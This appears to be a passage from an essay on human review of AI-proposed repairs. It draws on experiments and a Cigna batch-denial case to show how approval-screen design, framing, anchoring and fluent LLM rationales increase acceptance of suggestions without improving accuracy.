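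Many of the causes the practitioners named fit the checking rule. Junior analysts lack the knowledge to spot a fault, which lowers *p*. Heavy workloads and exhaustion raise *c*. Analysts who share a decision with an AI feel less personally accountable for it, which lowers *L*. One head of security asked who would be responsible if a model made a mistake: the analyst, the manager, the head of security or the vendor. If nobody has settled that, each of them can reasonably expect the loss to fall on someone else.

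The practitioners also disagreed about which fixes need a check. One analyst thought automated responses were too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous and said wrongly locking an account is "not a big deal" because an administrator can unlock it the next day. For an ordinary account, skipping the check may well be reasonable. A manager gave examples of mistakes that would disrupt the business, such as blocking a legitimate partner's website or isolating a critical server. A reviewer who has approved many harmless lockouts may approve one of these disruptive fixes just as quickly.

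## How the layout of the choice steers acceptance

Most approval screens make one answer easier to give than the other. An option may already be ticked, one button may accept fifty suggestions at once, or rejecting a suggestion may open a form that approving it does not. These features have no bearing on whether the fix is right, so where they raise acceptance they count as persuasive presentation, even if nobody meant to persuade.

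### The effort of disagreeing

Refusing a suggestion often takes more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested how this extra work affects people's answers. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Each person saw ten tables and judged whether the value given for each was correct. Some participants only had to mark a wrong value as wrong, while others also had to type the right one. The researchers had prepared the "AI" values by hand, so they controlled where the errors were.

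Participants who had to type a correction marked fewer values as wrong. They accepted more of the wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the other participants, but this small advantage disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI.

The seven tables that counted towards the score contained four wrong values and three right ones, so accuracy could hold steady only if acceptance of right values rose by more percentage points than acceptance of wrong ones. The typing therefore made people more willing to accept values without making them worse at telling right from wrong. Accepting more wrong values in return for more right ones may be reasonable when copying emissions figures, but it is less so for repairs if one bad fix does more harm than several needless refusals.

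The checking rule can be extended to cover this effort. Suppose a reviewer thinks a suggestion is wrong with probability *q*, refusing it takes *d* worth of effort, and *L* is again what the reviewer loses if a wrong suggestion takes effect. Refusing pays only if

*q* · *L* > *d*

If approving a bad fix would lose $100 and refusing takes effort worth $1, a reviewer should refuse once they think the chance that the fix is bad exceeds 1%. If refusing means writing a replacement patch, which takes effort worth $20, the threshold rises to 20%, so a reviewer who is 15% sure that something is wrong would approve the patch. This calculation leaves out the harm of rejecting a good fix, which would raise the threshold further.

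Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group has flagged. In software, a reviewer could reject a suspect patch and leave the replacement to a colleague. A designer could also make approval take more effort, for instance by asking for a written reason first.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else in the study. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. More than half of the scored values were wrong, which favours anyone inclined to reject them, so an employer can't conclude from this result that sceptics make better reviewers. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong, the same inclination would mostly lead people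 to reject good ones.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues think it may have been too small, or that the difficulty of the task limited performance more than motivation did. The kinds of error people missed support the second explanation. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a spelling error, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

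Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made little difference. An earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues, which Beck and colleagues cite, found that people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three tables may be too few to form a habit, while a reviewer who has seen correct patches for months may already have one.

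### Pre-selected answers and "accept all"

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who agreed was 42% when the preset answer was no, 82% when it was yes, and 79% when they had to choose without a preset answer. Changing the answer took almost no effort, so effort alone is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap between the two defaults. People may also read a default as a recommendation.

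A pre-ticked "approve" might influence people less on a repair screen than on a donor form, because the repair system has already made a recommendation. There is little direct evidence either way. A screen with no preset answer would avoid the problem but would add one click per suggestion.

The ICLR machine-learning conference used the opposite default in 2025, when it introduced AI feedback for reviewers, the researchers who assess submitted papers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* that reviewers submitted their own reviews first. The system then emailed some of them optional suggestions to make the text clearer or more specific, and if they did nothing, their own version stood. In a trial with more than 20,000 reviews, 43% received suggestions, and reviewers revised about a quarter of the reviews. Vague wording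 in a review is less urgent than an overloaded power line, and the conference did not test a version that applied the changes automatically, so the trial can't show how much the default mattered.

An "accept all" button replaces the separate decisions with a single one. Within a batch approved this way, the reviewer accepts every suggestion, right or wrong, so discrimination between them is zero however carefully the reviewer considered the batch as a whole. If 2% of suggestions are wrong, a batch of 50 contains one bad fix on average, and about 64% of such batches contain at least one. When a batch contains exactly one, a reviewer who reads five of the 50 suggestions at random has a 10% chance of finding it. To reject it, the reviewer must then open the batch and deal with the other 49 some other way, so refusing again takes more work than accepting.

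Approving suggestions in a batch makes more sense when they are identical, such as the same software update for 50 machines. One careful check then covers them all, although a mistake in it affects all 50 machines. The "don't ask again" option in Claude Code is riskier because the user approves commands that the agent has not yet written.

### Batch sign-off at Cigna

A case from American health insurance shows batch approval on a large scale. A program proposed refusals to pay, and a qualified person had to sign them. This arrangement is similar to the review of AI-proposed fixes, although the software was not generative AI.

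In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") at the insurer Cigna. The software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the codes don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

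Internal documents showed that reviewers denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

The cost of reviewing claims explains much of the design of Cigna's batch sign-off. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, involving a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the tests on the list typically cost. Cigna had therefore paid many of these claims without looking at them. Batch sign-off made denials cheap, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so few mistaken denials would be challenged.

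Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, was one patient who did appeal, after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. An outside reviewer eventually judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. A single reversal is weak evidence of how many denials were wrong. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but if the list of diagnoses was sound, most of the denials could still have been correct because of the list, with the doctors' signatures adding nothing.

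Cigna disputes the report. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it reviews are paid automatically, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Cigna says no patient is denied care, because the review happens after treatment, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with an updated code. It describes the software as simple code matching, without algorithms, AI or machine learning. It also says its medical directors review the claims where codes don't match, which contradicts the former employees' accounts.

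Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, barred three of the six plaintiffs from suing over the use of PxDx. Cigna had submitted evidence that it denied their claims by other means, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. For the other three, the judge had to take the allegations as true at that stage, and reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the software.

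Cigna argued that its doctors' sign-off satisfied health plans that promised a decision by a medical director. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected the idea that software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling was about what the plans require and did not establish what the doctors did.

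In August 2026, the case was still in the evidence-gathering stage. Two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request class-action status. The existing schedule put the trial at the end of November 2027.

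### One proposal or several

A screen that shows several proposals, as TenneT's GridOptions tool does, makes the reviewer compare them. But the comparison only helps if the proposals differ in ways that matter. If they all rest on the same wrong diagnosis, the reviewer can compare them carefully and still choose a bad fix. The list should also include "none of these", or it will suggest that one of the proposals must be right.

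The order of a list also affects what people choose. In *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked students' eyes during web searches and secretly rearranged some of the results. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when those links were less relevant. Operators who receive a ranked list of switching actions may do the same. If the ranking is good, favouring the top options is reasonable, and shuffling the list would throw away useful information. An operator who wants to test the ranking could simulate the second and third candidates as well as the first.

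### The same repair as a gain or a loss

Wording can change a choice even when the facts stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although the outcomes and their probabilities were the same for both groups. People tended to avoid risk when the outcomes sounded like gains and to accept it when they sounded like losses.

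Suppose an AI system proposes a repair to a network that suffers 50 outages a year. The screen could read "prevents 90% of outages" or "leaves 10% of outages". Both mean 45 fewer outages a year, with five remaining, but people would probably approve the repair more often with the first wording. Showing both numbers would reduce this effect.

Unlike the disease problem, this example describes one option in two ways and involves no gamble. A medical study comes closer to it. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients out of 100 would survive each stage, including 90 who would live through surgery, while others read how many would die, including 10 during or soon after surgery. In one version, 18% chose radiation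 when given the survival figures and 44% when given the mortality figures. Doctors were about as susceptible to the wording as patients, so expertise may not protect reviewers either.

The disease problem may be more relevant to risky repairs. A reviewer who reads that a line will certainly overload without action faces a sure loss, and Tversky and Kahneman's result suggests that the reviewer may then be more willing to gamble on an uncertain fix. Neither study involved advice from a machine. Few studies seem to have directly tested gain and loss wording in AI recommendations, so the size of its effect on the approval of repairs is unknown.

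### How a proposed fix narrows the search

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one encounters. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people before asking them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

A proposed fix can anchor a reviewer on a cause as well as a remedy. If a website stops responding and the system proposes restarting a server that has run out of memory, the reviewer will probably check memory use. If it is high, the restart looks right, and the reviewer may never consider that an expired security certificate is keeping customers out. Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues in which people anchored more strongly on AI advice when they had less time, as is common during repairs.

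In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) models this narrowing in safety engineering, where analysts list the ways a machine such as a care robot could cause harm. The "competence shadow" is the set of hazards that people fail to consider because they started from an AI's list. Siddique measures quality as the share of all hazards that end up on the final list, and assumes that an analyst working alone finds 85% of them and the AI finds 65%.

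If the analyst kept their full ability while reviewing the AI's list, the pair would find about 95%. But four effects reduce what the analyst adds. The AI's categories make 20% of the possible hazards hard to think of. The analyst spends 70% of the effort on verifying what the AI found, leaving 30% to search for what it missed. The analyst then drops 30% of the hazards that the AI did not also find, out of self-doubt. Finally, managers cut the available time by 40% because the AI's draft arrived so quickly. Siddique multiplies the remaining fractions by the analyst's original ability:

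0.8 · 0.3 · 0.7 · 0.6 · 0.85 ≈ 0.086

The analyst therefore finds fewer than 9% of the hazards that the AI missed. The final list contains 68% of all hazards, only three percentage points more than the AI's own list and 17 points less than the analyst would have found alone.

Siddique compares this with other ways of dividing the work. The published figures are based on one analyst when people review the AI's list but three when people and the AI work separately, which makes working separately look better than it should. The table adds the missing cases, calculated with the same formulas.

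| Arrangement | Hazards found, one analyst | Hazards found, three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts review the AI's list | 68% | 73% |
| Analysts and AI work separately, then combine their lists | 84% | 88% |
| Analyst makes a list first, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% | not modelled |

Separate work keeps a clear advantage with equal staffing, but with one analyst it finds slightly fewer hazards than the 85% the analyst would find without AI. The model also implies that reviewing the AI's list beats working alone only if the AI finds a large enough share of the hazards. Siddique puts that threshold at 74%, but the formula gives about 84%, nearly the analyst's own 85%.

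These percentages all depend on inputs that Siddique chose as plausible but did not measure. Multiplying the four effects is also an assumption, since a reviewer short of time may drop verification first and keep searching. Siddique also assumes that reviewers keep everything the AI got right, and the model counts only missing hazards, not wrong entries, so it describes errors of omission better than the approval of a bad fix.

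The 90% figure for making a list first also assumes that time pressure doesn't affect the analyst's initial work. Siddique writes that it can affect this work too, but the formula leaves it out. If managers cut the time for the initial work by the same 40%, the figure falls to about 67%, no better than reviewing the AI's list.

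## What a written rationale adds to a recommendation

A system that proposes restarting a server will often explain why. The rationale might describe a memory leak, cite a rise in memory use and predict that the restart will bring the website back. A reviewer can use it to judge whether the restart is a good idea. But a language model can write an equally fluent rationale for a restart that won't help, and then it only makes a bad fix easier to accept.

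In most experiments that compare a recommendation with and without a written rationale, the rationale makes people agree more often without making them right more often. The main exception is a study of radiologists. Still, regulators ask for explanations and vendors advertise them, as Wright (2026) notes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*.

### When a rationale is evidence

A rationale should raise a reviewer's confidence only as far as it is likelier to accompany a right suggestion than a wrong one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this exact:

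odds after reading = *k* · odds before reading

The odds are the chance that the suggestion is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The likelihood ratio, *k*, is the share of right suggestions that come with a convincing rationale, divided by the share of wrong ones that do.

Suppose a suggestion is 80% likely to be right, which means odds of 4 to 1, and convincing rationales accompany 90% of right suggestions and 85% of wrong ones. The ratio of those two rates, *k*, is about 1.06. Multiplying the odds by *k* gives about 4.2 to 1, so a convincing rationale should raise the reviewer's confidence from 80% to about 81%. Out of 1,000 such suggestions, 720 right ones and 170 wrong ones would have a convincing rationale, and 720 out of 890 is also about 81%.

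A reviewer who believes a convincing rationale is three times as likely to accompany a good fix as a bad one will, after reading one, raise their estimate that the fix is good from 80% to 92%. That leaves an estimated 8% chance that the fix is bad, when the real chance is 19%.

In this example, reviewers can learn more from a poor rationale than from a good one. Only 110 of the 1,000 suggestions lack a convincing rationale, and 80 of those are right, so a reviewer's confidence in such a suggestion should fall to 73%. If an organisation had a model rewrite every weak rationale until it was convincing, reviewers would lose this warning. Once *k* reaches 1, if the text still leads reviewers to accept more suggestions, the increase is due entirely to persuasive presentation.

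There is reason to expect *k* to be close to 1 when a language model writes the text. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that a model produces both its recommendation and its rationale by predicting likely text. They therefore treat the rationale as a plausible story that fits the recommendation, not as an account of how the model reached it. A model can also produce such a story for a wrong recommendation.

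A reviewer can learn much more by checking the specific claims in a rationale than by judging its overall plausibility. Suppose the rationale for the restart gives the time at which memory ran out, and claims of this kind prove true for 95% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones. A reviewer who only reads the claim learns almost nothing from it. One who confirms it in the server's records can go from 80% to 90% confidence that the suggestion is right, and one who finds it false should drop to 25%.

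### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, separated the effect of a rationale from that of the recommendation itself. The 228 participants decided whether each of 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity should advance. The researchers counted 72 participants as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 came from its wider community.

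The screeners used a list of criteria, some factual and some a matter of judgement. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry and named the criteria behind each fail. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a bare recommendation, and a recommendation with a written rationale. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in total.

According to Wright, the newest (2026) version of the study found that bare recommendations improved the screeners' decisions but recommendations with a rationale did not, even though the screeners followed them more. The increase in compliance was largest when GPT-4 recommended rejection. An independent expert panel disagreed with some of those recommendations, and the screeners rejected more entries that the panel would have advanced.

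*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the technology firm Okoone, gives more figures from this version. The panel had four experts. Screeners agreed with the AI's recommendation about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, and 54% of the time when they had not seen it. If these rounded figures are right, the recommendation alone accounts for most of the AI's influence. The rationale seems to have changed which recommendations screeners followed more than how many they followed.

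Earlier drafts had somewhat different conclusions. Harvard's D3 dates the first draft to 2024, and Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) presented the second as *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*.

| Version | Effect on compliance | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than bare ones, but only on subjective criteria | Not a main finding |
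| 2025 | Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially for rejections | Both AI conditions beat no AI, and the rationale added nothing |
| 2026 | A rationale increased compliance, especially with rejections | Only the bare recommendation improved quality |

The 19% figure compares screeners who had AI advice with those who had none, so it doesn't measure what the rationale added. All three versions describe the same 228 people and 48 entries, so the analysis changed, not the data.

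Two findings remain after the revisions. Rationales made people more likely to follow recommendations, and they did not improve decisions more than a recommendation alone did. It is less certain whether rationales made decisions worse. Even if the true difference between the two conditions were small, a study could find a statistically significant gain from recommendations alone and no significant gain when rationales were added.

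The benchmark is also based on expert opinion. An entry counts as wrongly rejected if the experts would have advanced it, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded.

Okoone reports that the researchers think people find rejection easier to justify under uncertainty because it leaves things as they are. If reviewers of repairs share this tendency, they might too readily accept a well-written case for leaving a fault alone. The experiment did not test this.

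Lane and colleagues believe that the written rationale took the place of screeners' own checks. The first draft of their paper offers some evidence from mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale. Clicking may have helped them find a mistake in the recommendation. But, as the researchers note, screeners who already disagreed may have clicked around for reasons to support their view.

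### Three strengths of persuasion

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, predicted that a more persuasive rationale would increase agreement and reduce accuracy.

The researchers recruited 320 people online. Half judged from a short profile whether a student had passed a course, and half judged whether a person in an American census earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it. After each of the 20 test decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

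People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral rationale than when it came alone. The mildly persuasive text had a similar but statistically weaker effect. The extreme version did not increase agreement further, perhaps because participants found its exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

It may seem odd that people can follow a fairly good AI more often without becoming more accurate. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who refuses a wrong prediction automatically gives the right one, so

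change in accuracy = *a* · (change in *r*) − (1 − *a*) · (change in *w*)

where *a* is the share of predictions that are right, and *r* and *w* are again the acceptance rates for right and wrong ones. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If a rationale raised both acceptance rates by five percentage points, accuracy would rise by only 0.7 · 5 − 0.3 · 5 = 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. If acceptance of wrong predictions rose more than twice as fast as acceptance of right ones, there would be no gain at all.

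In an unplanned follow-up analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. The rationales therefore did not help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and may have made them worse at it.

The extreme text also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the last word had appeared. About 30% of participants who saw only a prediction or a prediction with a neutral rationale were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive rationale, but this difference could be due to chance.

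### Text about a different case

If the presence of text matters more than its strength, an explanation of something else might work almost as well. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models as judges instead of people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimated how far off a statistical model's forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use were. The models had the same data for every judgement. For some judgements they also had an explanation of the forecast, and for others a placebo, which was an explanation of a different week's forecast.

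The judges were right 45% of the time without an explanation, 48% with the real one and 46% with the placebo, and these differences are small enough to be chance. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively, so it was only about a tenth of a point higher with either explanation. That increase was statistically significant for the real explanation and just short of significant for the placebo, but the two did not differ significantly from each other.

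Another experiment by Lukassen and colleagues is more relevant to repairs. They fed the forecasting model false figures for past electricity use, too low in the cold season and too high in the warm one, and asked the judges which forecasts were reliable. Without explanations, the judges accepted 95% of the sound forecasts and 70% of those based on false data. With explanations, they accepted 98% and 85%. The gap between the two rates fell from 25 percentage points to 13 because the explanations described the false figures as if they were normal.

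A repair system with a broken sensor could fail in the same way. Its rationale might describe the sensor reading correctly but support an unnecessary repair. The experiment can't show whether human reviewers would notice, although Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people are even more susceptible to fluent text. The experiment applies more directly to systems in which one language model checks another's proposals.

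### Lay people and physicians

Reviewers who know the subject should be better at judging a rationale. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined this in separate experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. They described the study in a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026.

The lay people looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and how confident it was. Some also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the prediction, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. A separate image model had made the prediction, and GPT-4V wrote a justification for it afterwards.

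The table shows how much AI advice changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the largest effect of any format, raising accuracy by 4.8 points over the bare prediction when the AI was right and lowering accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, they improve average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. They improved it here because the AI was right 83% of the time, not because people got better at spotting its mistakes. The overall differences between the formats were not statistically significant, but the extra harm from written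 explanations when the AI was wrong was significant.

One of the AI's mistakes illustrates why people found the text hard to resist. The AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and its explanation pointed out that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but unusual harmless moles can have it too. The observation was therefore plausible but had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it did little to separate the two diagnoses. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

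The physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by about 26 percentage points when they saw only the prediction and by about 18 when they also read an explanation. The text was the least helpful format for them, although the difference from the bare prediction could be due to chance. But physicians who read the text had a better idea of when to doubt themselves. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI.

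When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the physicians were right only about one time in nine to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores the same as before. Better evidence of resilience is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

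The experiments also varied when people saw the AI's advice. Some participants answered first and then saw it, while others saw it before answering and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Average final accuracy was about the same either way. However, seeing the advice first made more people what Xu and colleagues call deferential, meaning that they were right only about images the AI got right. It also led to worse results in both groups when the AI was wrong.

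Among lay people, the share of deferential participants rose by 8.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, for those who read written explanations. Each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so that rise amounts to three or four people. The direction still makes sense, because a physician who already has a diagnosis in mind can test the text against it. Xu told Columbia's biomedical informatics department in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that for a less experienced user, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". Much the same may be true of an expert who reads the explanation first, which is one argument for judge-first review.

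### Radiologists who did better with longer explanations

Written reasoning helped radiologists in another experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 real cases from a medical journal to 101 American radiologists, who had almost 14 years of medical experience on average. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis.

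A control group worked without AI. The other participants received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

Radiologists given step-by-step AI explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those given the short answer. Neither the short answer nor the list of five significantly improved accuracy over working without AI. The advantage of step-by-step explanations over the list held for both general and specialised radiologists.

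This is the strongest evidence for rationales, and it comes from experienced professionals doing their own kind of work. But it is less clear that the explanation itself caused the 7.2-point advantage. The margin of error runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and the advantage was not statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills. The short answer, which averaged 63 words against 189 for the step-by-step version, also sometimes gave brief reasons.

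The step-by-step group also had better advice to follow, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. The step-by-step format kept its advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right. They also ran an analysis limited to cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 90% with short answers, but the difference was not significant. They note that this analysis leaves out the cases in which AI support mattered most.

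Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's errors. The table shows how often radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis. The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 91–94% | 30% |
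| Five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists accepted more of GPT-4's right diagnoses when it gave step-by-step explanations than when it gave short answers, but they followed its wrong advice about as often. They followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94%) than when it was right (91%), which suggests they were not checking the reasoning carefully. GPT-4 gave only four wrong diagnoses with step-by-step explanations, so the figure for wrong advice depends heavily on those cases.

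The list of five did much worse, although it contained the most text. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists still followed it in most cases. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. If so, offering several proposals can narrow a reviewer's search even when each comes with reasons.

### Do rationales help by making checks cheaper?

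These results may differ because some explanations save more work than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* quotes the researcher Vasconcelos, who argues that people are more likely to think about an explanation when it is simpler than the task itself. In an earlier reading comprehension experiment, people could check an AI's answer by doing the reading themselves or by working through its summary and explanation. The two methods were equally hard, and people tended to accept the answer without doing either.

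Under the checking rule, a check is worthwhile for the reviewer when *e* · *p* · *L* > *c*. A good rationale makes the check easier, which lowers *c*, for example by naming the log entry that would confirm the fault. But a convincing rationale also lowers the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, *e*, which makes a check look less worthwhile.

If a bad fix would cost $100 and a check finds 80% of faults, the reviewer whose confidence rose from 80% to 92% expects a check to prevent an average loss of $16 before reading the rationale and about $6 afterwards. If the rationale also cuts the cost of checking from $10 to $8, they will stop checking even though it has become cheaper. If it cuts the cost to $2, they will still check. A reviewer who gave the rationale its proper weight would expect a check to prevent a loss of about $15 and would check in both cases.

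Some of the evidence fits this account well. In the first draft of the MIT Solve study, rationales increased compliance on subjective criteria, where there is nothing definite to look up, but not on factual criteria, which screeners could check against the application. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the student's or worker's profile was already on the screen, and reading it could not settle whether the student had passed. The rationale gave participants no easier way to check the recommendation, and it did not improve accuracy.

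The medical studies fit less well. Physicians know enough to check an explanation of a skin disease, but written explanations improved their accuracy no more than the prediction alone did. Lay people could compare a mole with similar images without medical vocabulary, but when the AI was wrong, those images reduced their accuracy more than the prediction alone did. The images may have misled them because every image had the diagnosis that the AI had chosen.

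The radiology study should offer the strongest support for the ease-of-checking account, because step-by-step reasoning gives an expert several claims to test. Such reasoning did coincide with better diagnoses, but if easier checking were the reason, radiologists should have rejected more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. On present evidence, ease of checking is a better explanation for why many rationales fail than for why some succeed.

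A rationale can also give reviewers information to combine with their own knowledge. Suppose a grid operator knows that a crew is about to disconnect a line for maintenance. A bare recommendation to switch current through a substation might look fine, but a rationale showing that the plan depends on that line would expose the problem at once. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. Removing rationales altogether would therefore deprive reviewers of useful information, at least when they have knowledge that the system lacks.

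A quicker check is also useful only to the extent that it can find faults. In the earlier example of the website with an expired security certificate, an AI system that diagnosed a lack of memory might link to a graph of memory use in its rationale. The reviewer can confirm in seconds that memory is nearly full, but that may be true whether or not it caused the fault. A more useful rationale would include a test whose result should differ if the diagnosis were wrong, such as whether the site still responds to a request that doesn't need the certificate.

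## How length, fluency and confident tone change trust

An AI system could justify restarting a server in one sentence, such as "Memory ran out at 14:02, which probably stopped the website." It could also write that the shortage "undoubtedly" stopped the website, add two paragraphs on how servers manage memory, and format it all as bullet points. Both versions give the reviewer the same fact to check. The claims are the content of the rationale, while its length, wording, formatting and tone are its style. Words such as "probably" are only style unless the system is wrong more often when it uses them, in which case they are also useful content.

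A clear, orderly report used to be evidence that a diagnosis was right, because an engineer usually has to think a fault through to write about it clearly. If polished reports accompany 80% of an engineer's right diagnoses and 40% of the wrong ones, polish has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a reader who was 80% sure of a diagnosis should be 89% sure after seeing a polished report. A language model can write equally well in support of a wrong answer, so the ratio for its reports is close to 1, and a reader who gives polish the same weight as before will be too confident.

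### Fluency and the two routes of persuasion

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to call the easily read statements true. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that fluent AI explanations can also mislead people about how much they understand, because it is hard to tell understanding an explanation from having read a smooth one. A reviewer could then approve a bad fix while sincerely believing they understood it.

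The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguish between a central route to persuasion, where people weigh the arguments, and a peripheral route, where they rely on cues such as the author's status or the number of arguments. In their 1984 paper *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, students read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a new compulsory exam. Some students expected to face the exam themselves, while others learned that it was many years away. The quality of the arguments mattered more to the students who expected to face the exam, and the number of arguments mattered more to the others.

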